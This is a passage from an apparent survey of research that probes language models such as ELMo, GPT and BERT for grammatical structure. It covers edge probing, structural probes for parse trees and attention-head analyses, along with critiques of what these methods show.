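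One of Peters and colleagues' tests avoids this problem because it doesn't train a probe. They took 904 sentences in which a pronoun refers back to something earlier in the same sentence, as "it" refers to "government" in one of their examples. For each pronoun, they chose the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after subtracting the average vector of the surrounding phrase and ruling out nouns that differed in number. With vectors from the best layers, this method was correct 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 41% for always choosing the nearest noun of the right number, 47% for always choosing the first, and 64% for a specialised system trained on labelled examples.

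This test had no labels for a classifier to memorise, so the networks' vectors for pronouns must already have been close to those for the nouns they refer to. When the researchers stopped ruling out nouns that didn't match the pronoun in number, the networks' accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 points, while that of the two simple rules fell by 12 to 14. The vectors already largely reflected number, so ruling out those nouns had helped the networks little.

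### Watching structure appear during training

Another way to separate training from architecture is to probe one network repeatedly while it learns. Its design and size stay the same, so any improvement must come from training. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues did this for text and speech models in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). For text, they used Pythia, a family of next-word models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. For speech, they used Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns to fill in hidden stretches of recorded sound.

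They trained a linear probe to make the distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between those words in the dependency tree, and scored it by how well the two sets of distances agreed, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores rose with training in both kinds of model. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights reached 0.81, and Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion reached only 0.82, so the grammar score levelled off early as models grew. The score of a similar probe for the meanings of nouns, which tested, for instance, whether "dog" is closer to "mammal" than to "river", rose from 0.29 to 0.41 between the same two models.

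The speech model learned the sounds of English first, then a partial representation of word meanings, then grammar. Each stage needed roughly ten times as much training data as the one before. According to the paper's summary, text models also learn in a sequence, but Orhan and colleagues compared the timing of the stages only in the speech model. They also leave open whether word meaning comes before grammar. Speech models trained on music or French did nearly as well on word meanings as those trained on English, which suggests that much of the score came from similar-sounding names, such as "dog" and "hunting dog".

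Models trained on music and environmental noise, with almost no speech, also got fairly high scores for grammar. Neighboring words are often linked in the syntax tree, so a probe can get many distances roughly right by treating the sentence as a chain. Orhan and colleagues therefore compared each model's distances with those in a simple chain as well as those in the real tree. Only the models trained on English speech matched the tree better than the chain, so the other models' scores were not good evidence that they had learned grammar.

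*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) suggests what changes inside a text model in the meantime. It followed individual features (patterns of activity) as a Pythia model with about a billion weights trained, and ranked them by their effect on the model's choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the most influential features responded to particular word pieces or to irregular forms such as "woman". By 4 billion, some responded to whole classes of words, such as nouns for groups of people. This is only one model, but the ranking is based on the model's own predictions, so it doesn't depend on what a probe can learn from labelled data.

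## 2019: What ELMo, GPT and BERT add to plain word vectors

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues measured how much each network's contextual vectors add to plain word vectors, and for which kinds of structure. Many of the experiments described so far used networks trained for the purpose, but they probed networks that people were already building software on: ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT, and CoVe, an older encoder trained to translate English into German.

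### How edge probing works

Their method, edge probing, turns every task into the same kind of question. The probe receives one or two spans (a span is a word or a run of neighbouring words) and has to label the span or the relation between the two. A single sentence, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", supplies questions for five tasks:

| Task | Span or spans | Correct answer |
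| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun |
| Constituents (phrases) | "is a global brand" | verb phrase |
| Named entities | "Disney" | organization |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | "is" and "The important thing about Disney" | the role the phrase plays for the verb |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | true, they refer to the same thing |

A sixth task is naming dependency links. Relation classification means identifying how two things are related, for instance that the pressure caused the burst in a sentence about a burst pipe. The semantic proto-role task, which has two datasets called SPR1 and SPR2, covers properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what was happening. A harder coreference test uses pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically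 refer to the characters or the audiences, and only the meaning shows which is intended.

The probe first reduces each word's vector to 256 numbers. It then combines the vectors $e_i$ inside a span into one:

$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i e_i$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and the probe learns how to set them, so it could learn to give "thing" more weight than "the" in "The important thing about Disney". The sum includes only tokens in the span. A two-layer classifier takes the combined vector, or both vectors if there are two spans, and gives each possible label its own probability.

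For ELMo, GPT and BERT, each vector in this sum is a weighted mix of all the network's layers, including the bottom layer of plain word vectors. Since the probe always has all the information the lexical baseline has, any gain must come from context.

Because each label gets a separate probability, the probe can assign several labels or none, and simple accuracy doesn't fit well. Tenney and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

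$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

P (precision) is the share of the probe's labels that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of the correct labels that the probe finds. If there are ten correct labels and the probe assigns eight, six of them correctly, then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the 0 to 100 scale used below.

### Large gains on grammar, small ones on meaning

The table compares the three main encoders with the lexical baseline for ELMo. GPT's own baseline averages 73.0 and BERT-large's 75.2.

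| Task | ELMo's plain word vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (ordinary text) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
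| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 75.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 87.3 |

On dependencies, ELMo's context removes about two thirds of the errors that the probe makes with plain word vectors. It also removes about two thirds of the errors on parts of speech, though the gain is only 6.3 points because most words' part of speech can be identified without context. On SPR2 the gain is 1.0 point, about the size of the margin of error. On the Winograd puzzles ELMo gains nothing, and its score is close to chance.

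Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual encoders add more about syntax than about meaning. Their best evidence comes from semantic roles. Core roles, such as who pushed and who was pushed, are closely tied to grammar, while others, such as the purpose or cause of an action, depend more on meaning. The lexical baseline does about equally well on both (73.6 and 75.4), but ELMo gains 19.0 points on core roles and only 8.8 on the rest. The text and the probe are the same for both, so they can't explain the difference.

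The largest gain, 22.1 points, is on relation classification, which is supposed to need semantic reasoning. This does not necessarily contradict the conclusion, because many of the answers can be guessed from a word like "caused" anywhere in the sentence. When Tenney and colleagues added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the lexical baseline, the baseline captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

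The small gains on meaning could partly reflect small datasets. The probe learned from about 4,900 labelled items for SPR2 and 1,800 for the Winograd puzzles, compared with 2.1 million for parts of speech. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, since fewer than 7,000 sentences were enough for a large gain on relations.

BERT-large does best on every task in the table. Its biggest reliable lead over ELMo is 7.4 points on ordinary coreference, which nearly halves ELMo's errors. Its 7.8-point lead on the Winograd puzzles is less reliable, because scores ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s across repeated runs. BERT-large is much bigger than ELMo and was trained on about four times as much text, so these results don't show why it leads.

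### GPT and reading from left to right

GPT matches ELMo's average score even though GPT's vectors contain no information about later words. One reason may be that edge probing gives the probe the vectors for all the words being labeled. To label the link between "chef" and "was", the probe receives both vectors, and the one for "was" can already reflect "chef". In the constituent task, the probe receives the vectors for the whole phrase.

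GPT is at a greater disadvantage when a probe sees only one word's vector. Liu and colleagues ran linear probes on a mostly different set of tasks, and many of these probes had to label a word from its vector alone. GPT's best layer averaged 75.0, compared with 81.6 for ELMo, 85.1 for BERT-large and 59.9 for GloVe's fixed word vectors. On supertags, which often depend on whether an object follows the verb, GPT scored 82.7 and ELMo 93.3. Liu and colleagues attributed GPT's weakness to processing text only from left to right, and noted that it was trained on lowercase text, which makes names harder to recognise.

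So a network that only predicts the next word holds a lot of information about how a word relates to earlier ones. This matters for later systems because most large language models also read from left to right.

Liu and colleagues' results also bear on whether the information takes a simple form, which edge probing can't show because its classifier has two layers. Their linear probes on BERT-large scored slightly higher on average than the best earlier systems built for each task (85.1 against 83.4). They did much worse at finding names in text, scoring 84.4 against the specialised system's 91.4.

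### How much neighbouring words explain

The context that raises a probe's score could be as little as an adjacent word. To measure this, Tenney and colleagues extended the lexical baseline by giving the probe the plain vectors for a word and one neighbour on each side. The probe learned from the labelled data how to combine them. Averaged over the tasks, it closed 72% of the gap between plain word vectors and ELMo. With two neighbours on each side, it closed 79%.

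The probe with the wider window, which sees two words on either side, recovered all 15.4 points that ELMo's vectors add on constituents. It also recovered most of ELMo's advantage on the other grammatical tasks. It fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and the roles that depend on meaning, where ELMo's gains are smaller but rely more on distant words.

This doesn't mean that ELMo learned only 28% of what it seemed to know, because the window probe learned from labelled examples how neighbouring words matter, while ELMo's vectors already reflected those words before any labels were used. But the result does make a high score on phrase labels weaker evidence that a network represents the structure of whole sentences, since a classifier that uses only words up to two positions away can get the same score.

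Tenney and colleagues' randomised ELMo clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the trained weights account for just over 70% of ELMo's improvement. Context adds nine points on average, of which roughly six and a half come from training and two and a half from the architecture alone.

The two percentages overlap, so they can't be added or subtracted. A random LSTM also mixes in neighbouring words, and part of training is learning to mix them usefully.

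### Links between distant words

The window probe and the random encoder are weakest when the linked words are far apart, so Tenney and colleagues split the dependency links by distance. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", five words separate "chef" from "was". A window of two words around each covers "who ran" and "the store", but not all five words.

The full ELMo's F1 score was only 7 points lower when eight words separated the linked words than when they were adjacent. Scores for the window probes and the random encoder fell quickly as the distance grew.

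This is better evidence for learned sentence structure than any of the averages. Links between neighbours are common enough to dominate an average, so a method that handles only those can still look good. A method that works at a distance of eight words must carry information across the sentence, and the random encoder's failure shows that ELMo's architecture alone doesn't do this well. However, the probe only named links, which is easier than finding them.

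### Translation gains as much as prediction

CoVe comes from a network trained on translation instead of next-word prediction. It averages 69.1 with its plain word vectors and 78.1 with its contextual ones, a gain of 9.0, compared with 9.1 for ELMo. By this measure, training on translation added about as much as training on prediction, and ELMo's 6.3-point lead over CoVe was already present in the plain word vectors.

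The gains over plain word vectors don't show that the two objectives teach the same amount, because the baselines differ. CoVe's plain vectors are GloVe's, while ELMo builds each word's vector from its letters and learned to do so during word prediction, which helps with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". A probe that starts lower also has more room to improve. On constituents, CoVe gains 25.4 points and ELMo 15.4, but CoVe starts 13 points lower and still finishes behind. On average, ELMo's context removes about 37% of the remaining errors, compared with about 29% for CoVe's.

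Other differences favour ELMo:

- CoVe learned from about 7 million sentences, and ELMo from a much larger collection of news text.
- The probe could use a mix of all ELMo's layers but only CoVe's top layer and its word vectors. When Tenney and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT and BERT, mixing the layers was worth 1 to 3 points.
- ELMo's training text resembles the news and web text in the probing tasks.

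GPT had learned from novels and ELMo from news, so the kind of text could have explained some of the difference between their scores. A copy of GPT trained on ELMo's news text scored only 0.15 points higher on average than the original, so the kind of text probably matters little. The amount of text, the choice of layers and the baseline remain confounds. Edge probing therefore shows that several kinds of training put grammar into a network's vectors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Zhang and Bowman's controlled comparison is better evidence about that.

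### Test questions that repeat the training data

Some of these scores may also be inflated because test items appear in the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets from Tenney's and Liu's groups and found many such items. If "Google" is always an organization in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test without any information about context.

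By their count, this kind of memorising could solve 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, the collection behind five of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks. It could solve 45% of the constituent items and 32% of the semantic-role items. The 98% is probably an upper limit, since a probe on ELMo's plain word vectors scored only 90.4 on parts of speech from the same collection.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that a probe could memorise and compared BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with versions that had random weights. Accuracy fell for both, but it fell further for the random versions in 11 of the 17 datasets. With a linear probe for splitting sentences into short phrases, BERT lost 12% of its accuracy and random BERT lost 25%. On semantic roles, using a probe with a hidden layer, BERT lost 5% and random BERT lost 15%. In most of the other six datasets the difference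 was negligible.

This supports the claim that training matters. Random encoders had looked competitive partly because memorising words helped on the tests, and a harder test separates them from trained encoders. It also makes the raw scores less informative. ELMo's 96.7 on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, and comparing it with the lexical baseline is more useful because that baseline can memorise words too.

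### Does BERT process language in stages?

Older language software worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing to look for the same sequence in BERT's layers.

They trained one probe on the bottom layer, another on the bottom two, and so on up to all of them. The improvement from adding layer $l$ is $\Delta^{(l)}$, and the "expected layer" for a task with L contextual layers is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

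$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

If the first layer adds 6 points, the second 3 and the third 1, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1) / 10, or 1.5. Parts of speech came earliest by this measure, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The weights learned by a probe with access to all the layers gave the same order.

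The two measures pointed to different parts of the network. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, most of the improvement for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the probe's learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early improvement to heuristic shortcuts, since a probe can guess many cases from shallow statistics, while hard cases may need the higher layers. A good score at a low layer may therefore show only that the cases were easy. They also warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and recommended combining probes with tests of a model's behaviour.

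The paper's single-sentence examples need the same caution. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. At higher layers, once probes could identify Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organization, the sports team. Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe this as the model revising a decision. But a separately trained probe produced the label at each layer, so the example shows the layer at which the information became readable, not that BERT first represented Toronto as a city and then revised this.

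The order of tasks across BERT's layers turned out to depend on the test data. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings but argued that they reflect the length of context each task needs. When they compared dependencies with named entities of similar length, the dependencies had the lower expected layer in every length group. But when they compared dependencies spanning nine words or more with entities of three to five words, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, they could put their seven tasks in 196 different orders.

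In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) also re-examined the evidence and concluded that a pipeline-like separation of the layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They think BERT's internal structure has a linguistic basis, but they found stronger regularities when they also considered a word's position in the sentence and variation between training runs.

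Studies of newer models support a loose version of the idea. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form best in the early layers and less well in later ones. They recovered the inflection in all layers, usually with accuracy above 90%. These patterns held across all the models. Inflection is an easy test, though, since the "-ed" in "walked" already marks the tense.

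In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 studies, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found that probes most often recover syntax best from the middle layers, and described the change from layer to layer as gradual and overlapping. Of the 147 studies that reported whether a probe found syntax, 85% found it, although studies that find nothing may be less likely to be published.

The review also found that probes recover information about equally often for all kinds of syntax, while the models themselves make more mistakes where grammar and meaning interact. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that a probe's success does not reliably measure how well a model uses that information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise reports that probing for syntax "fails to explain performance" on tests of specific grammatical rules.

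## 2019–2020: Parse trees in the geometry of ELMo and BERT

Tenney and colleagues gave their probes both ends of a link and trained them to predict its label, so their scores can't show whether a network's vectors contain a whole dependency tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for whole trees in ELMo and BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). Their structural probe tests whether words that are close together in the tree are also close together in some part of the network's vector space.

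### Turning a tree into distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "Dogs near trains bark", the links are Dogs–near, near–trains and Dogs–bark. "Trains" and "bark" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path runs through "near" and "Dogs". Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, so vectors that reproduce all the distances also encode the tree, except for the direction of each link.

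A network's vectors hold much more than grammar, so distances between the full vectors probably won't match the tree. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix $B$, which can keep some of the information in it and discard the rest. Suppose an encoder gave the four words these (invented) vectors, in which the last entry is 5 for nouns and 0 for other words:

| Word | Encoder's vector | Vector after multiplying by B |
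| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| trains | (1, 1, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) |
| bark | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The matrix in this example copies the first three entries and drops the fourth:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A real $B$ has 768 or 1,024 columns, one for each entry in the network's vectors, and each of its rows mixes all the entries using learned weights. The probe then computes the squared distance between two words:

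$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + \dots \quad \text{where } x = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by $B$, and adds up the squares of the entries. For "trains" and "bark", the difference after the transformation is (1, 1, −1), so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

| Pair | Links between them | Squared distance, full vectors | Squared distance after B |
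| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs, near | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Dogs, bark | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| near, trains | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Dogs, trains | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| near, bark | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| trains, bark | 3 | 28 | 3 |

After the transformation, every squared distance equals the tree distance. To get a parse from these distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link pairs of words from closest to farthest, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. Here the three pairs at distance 1 come first and connect the whole sentence.

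The undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS, is the percentage of true links that the method recovers. The tree from the transformed vectors scores 100%. The same procedure on the full vectors starts with Dogs–trains and near–bark, which are both wrong, and recovers one of the three links. A chain that links each word to the next gets Dogs–near and near–trains right but trains–bark wrong, so it scores 67%.

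### Why squared distance fits trees

In the example, each link has its own direction. Going from "Dogs" to "near" changes only the first entry, from "near" to "trains" only the second, and from "Dogs" to "bark" only the third. The path between any two words uses each of its links once, so the difference between their vectors has a 1 or −1 for every link on the path and a 0 everywhere else. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of this difference is the number of links on the path. The same method works for any tree if there are enough dimensions to give every link its own direction.

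Ordinary distances between points can't match the number of links between words in most trees. In "Yesterday dogs barked loudly", the other three words all depend on "barked", so each is one link from it and two links from the others. Two points that are each 1 away from "barked" can be 2 apart only if they are directly opposite each other, and three points can't all be opposite one another. Squared distances do match the link counts if "barked" is at the origin and the other three words are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

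Hewitt and Manning chose squared distance because it worked better in practice. They left the reason as an open question, but suggested that it might have to do with how training adjusts the probe. The geometry above is probably part of the answer. They also pointed out that squared distance is not a true distance, since the direct route between two points can be longer than a detour through a third. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the two steps through 1 add up to only 2. Taking the square root of every distance fixes this without changing the parse, because the pairs keep their order from closest to farthest.

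### Training the distance and depth probes

The probe learns $B$ from parsed sentences in the Penn Treebank by minimising

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T^\ell}(w_i^\ell, w_j^\ell) - d_B(h_i^\ell, h_j^\ell)^2 \right|$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences, $|s^\ell|$ is the length of a sentence, and $d_{T^\ell}$ is the distance between two words in its tree. For every pair of words, the formula measures the gap between the true distance and the distance the probe predicts. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length, the number of pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating.

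Suppose the matrix stretched the third direction and put "bark" at (0, 0, 2). Its squared distances to "Dogs", "near" and "trains" would be 4, 5 and 6 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Each is 3 too high and each pair counts twice, so the sentence would contribute 18/16, or 1.125, to the total. Training would shrink the third direction until the error disappeared, even though the minimum spanning tree was already correct. The probe therefore has to get all the distances right, including those between words that aren't directly linked.

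Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix that makes the squared length of a word's transformed vector, $\|Bh\|^2$, match the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the example, "bark" is the root, with depth 0, and "Dogs", "near" and "trains" have depths 1, 2 and 3. In any linked pair, the deeper word depends on the other. The matrix from the example wouldn't work here because it gives "Dogs" a length of zero, which would make it the root.

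### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines. The first was the left-to-right chain. The second used ELMo's plain word vectors, without context. The third gave each word an average of all the plain vectors in the sentence, weighted toward nearby words. The fourth passed the plain vectors through a contextual LSTM layer of ELMo's size with random weights. The table shows results for the best layers. The distance correlation is 1 if the probe ranks the distances between words exactly as the tree does. The last column is the share of sentences in which the depth probe (or the chain) picked the correct root.

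| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's plain word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of plain vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained contextual layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

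Plain word vectors do worse than the chain because they contain no information about word order. Passing them through a random layer adds 33 points, mostly because it adds that information. Hewitt and Manning found that the random layer's trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's trained layer adds 50 points, so training accounts for the other 17. The random layer misses 40% of the links, ELMo 23% and BERT-large 17.5%.

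This is strong evidence that training put sentence structure into ELMo's vectors. For BERT the comparison is less direct, because the untrained layer was an LSTM and BERT is a Transformer. BERT-large outperformed ELMo even though it had trained on less text (3.3 billion tokens, against 5.5 billion words for the version of ELMo that Hewitt and Manning used). Hewitt and Manning had also developed their hypothesis on LSTMs such as ELMo and applied it to BERT without changes, so they hadn't tailored the test to BERT.

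According to the paper's abstract, the results provide evidence that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the networks' geometry. "Entire" describes what the probe looks for, because it has to fit the distance between every pair of words in a sentence. The trees it recovers still contain errors. With 82.5% of links correct, a 20-word sentence has on average more than three wrong links.

### How many dimensions the trees need

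In the main experiments, $B$ was square, so a probe on BERT-large had just over a million weights. Hewitt and Manning then reduced the number of rows to see how many dimensions the probe needed to recover the trees. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, at most an eighth of the 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large. With 64 rows, the probe still has about 65,000 weights, more than the linear part-of-speech probe with 45 tags.

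ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same number of dimensions, which Hewitt and Manning found curious and didn't explain. Sentence length may be the reason. If every link in the parse tree gets its own direction, 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of 65 words, and Hewitt and Manning note that sentences of more than 50 words are rare in their test data. Using 64 dimensions has become a convention, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still does so for probes on current language models.

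### A stricter hypothesis

An ordinary probe for dependency links learns to identify the word that each word depends on, using any helpful pattern in the two words' vectors. The structural probe tests a narrower hypothesis, that after a single linear transformation, the distances between vectors match the distances between words in the parse tree, for every pair of words in every sentence. This restriction makes the probe less able to learn the grammar on its own. For instance, it fails on plain word vectors, although they contain useful clues to a word's part of speech.

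Reviewers asked why Hewitt and Manning didn't probe for the word each word depends on, as a parser does. They answered that a deeper probe would almost certainly find more links, but that they were testing for a strict form of syntactic knowledge. They also said they used distances because linguists disagree about some links, such as whether "near" or "trains" is the main word in "near trains". A network could follow either convention and still put most words at roughly the right distance.

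They said they tested only this hypothesis, so a network with a low score could still hold the tree in a form other than squared distance. Later researchers have loosened some of the probe's restrictions. *Derivational Probing* (2025) lists non-linear versions among the refinements, along with a 2021 test on a controlled set of sentences. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that also predicts each link's direction and type.

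In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt tried the probe on the agreement problem that Linzen and colleagues had studied. He used four example sentences, each with more plural nouns than the last between a singular subject and its verb. The probe placed the subject and verb close together in all four, though other parts of the trees contained mistakes, such as links between "the" and a verb. The result was largely the same when the verb had the wrong, plural form, which suggests that BERT was not just matching nouns and verbs by number. But the examples were hand-picked, and BERT's input included the verb, which a network has to predict in an agreement test.

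### The same structure in other languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied the probe to a version of BERT that Google had trained on text in 104 languages. They tested 11 of those languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. The average UUAS was 76.8, compared with 47.9 for the chain and 52.9 for the same network with random contextual weights. On English, the trained network scored 80.1 and the untrained one 57.4, a comparison missing from the first study.

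A probe trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh still averaged 70.4, so the network must store grammar in similar ways across languages. Chinese was the main exception. The probe trained on the other languages scored 51.3 on Chinese, compared with 66.3 for a probe trained on Chinese and 44.2 for the chain.

For each link between two words, Chi and colleagues also subtracted the dependent word's transformed vector from that of the word it depends on, and plotted the differences. These formed clusters that largely matched linguists' types of link, such as subject or adjectival modifier, and English and French links of the same type fell close together. The probe couldn't have memorised these types, because it had never received them as labels. However, the researchers judged the match by inspecting the plots.

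They also tested whether the probes depend on a language's word order. Probes trained on languages in which adjectives almost always come before the noun, such as English and German, found 84% of the links between French nouns and adjectives that come before them, and 86% when the adjective comes after. This is only limited evidence that the probes don't depend on word order, because French adjectives usually stand right next to their noun, whether before or after it, and a probe that favours neighbouring words would also find most of these links.

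### Grammar in BERT's attention

The structural probe has to learn tens of thousands of weights from labelled sentences, so some of its success may belong to the probe. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found evidence that needs much less training. They examined BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to another word's next vector. In each layer, BERT calculates several sets of these weights in parallel, called attention heads. The weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in one head is

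$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + e^{s_{i2}} + \dots + e^{s_{in}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $s_{ij}$ is a score. To get the score, the head computes one vector from each word's representation, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The weights from each word add up to 1. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in total.

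Clark and colleagues used each attention head as a classifier, without further training. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. They measured how often these predictions matched grammatical links in the Penn Treebank, and compared the best head for each type of link with the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word".

| Type of link | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
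| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | "the", "store" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | "ate", "bread" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | "was", "eaten" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | "to", "store" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and modifying noun | "restaurant", "kitchen" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | "dogs", "bark" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All links | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

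Some attention heads closely track particular grammatical relations, but Clark and colleagues report that no single head captures the whole dependency structure. The results are among the weaker ones for the relation between subject and verb, which agreement tests depend on.

The researchers trained no weights for this test, so no probe could memorise the answers. They did use labels to choose the best of 144 heads, in either direction, for each type of link. Picking the best of 288 candidates inflates its score a little, and they didn't test individual heads in an untrained BERT. But this could hardly explain a jump from 40% to 87% on direct objects. One head also did well at matching a noun or pronoun to an earlier mention of the same thing. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention, 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word, and 69%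 for a system of hand-written rules.

To measure how much grammar the heads hold together, Clark and colleagues trained a small probe to combine them. It scores word $i$ as the word that $j$ depends on by adding up the attention weights between them in both directions:

$$p(i|j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k \alpha_{ij}^k + u_k \alpha_{ji}^k\right)$$

With only 288 learned weights, this probe found 61% of the links with the correct direction. A second version, which could adjust the weights according to the two words, found 77%. Given "the" and "cat", for example, it could rely on the head that specialises in determiners. When this second probe was applied to the attention weights of a BERT with random contextual weights, it found 30%. A small network that saw only plain word vectors and the distance between the words found 58%. The first probe therefore barely beat a network that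 didn't use BERT, and the gap between 77% and 30% is better evidence that BERT's attention reflects syntax.

Clark and colleagues noted that 77% is close to the structural probe's score on BERT, and suggested that the vectors may not contain much more syntax than the attention weights. The comparison is rough because UUAS ignores the direction of a link and the structural probe uses only one layer at a time.

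A high attention weight doesn't always mean that a word matters. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates and ends stretches of text. From about layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to this marker has little effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the marker when the head's function doesn't apply. In the head for direct objects, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker.

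### "Emergent linguistic structure"

*Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020), published in *PNAS*, brought the two sets of results together. In self-supervision, the training signal comes from the text itself, as in word prediction. Manning, Clark and colleagues opposed the view, which they called dominant in linguistics, that such a network would only collect statistics about which words follow which. Their abstract concludes that modern language models learn "major aspects" of linguistic structure "without any explicit supervision".

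"Major aspects" is a fair description of probes that recover about four links out of five. The abstract is also more careful than Hewitt and Manning's, since it describes an "approximate reconstruction" of sentence trees. The networks learned "without any explicit supervision", but the matrix $B$ was fitted to sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. The single attention heads are better evidence of learning without supervision, because the labels were used only to choose among them.

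The evidence shows that training on text produces this structure, but not how much of it comes from word prediction in particular. The abstract describes a network that "simply tries to predict a masked word", which omits BERT's next-sentence task and doesn't describe ELMo. The paper calls next-word prediction the standard case of self-supervision for language, but neither BERT nor ELMo reads only from left to right, as GPT does.

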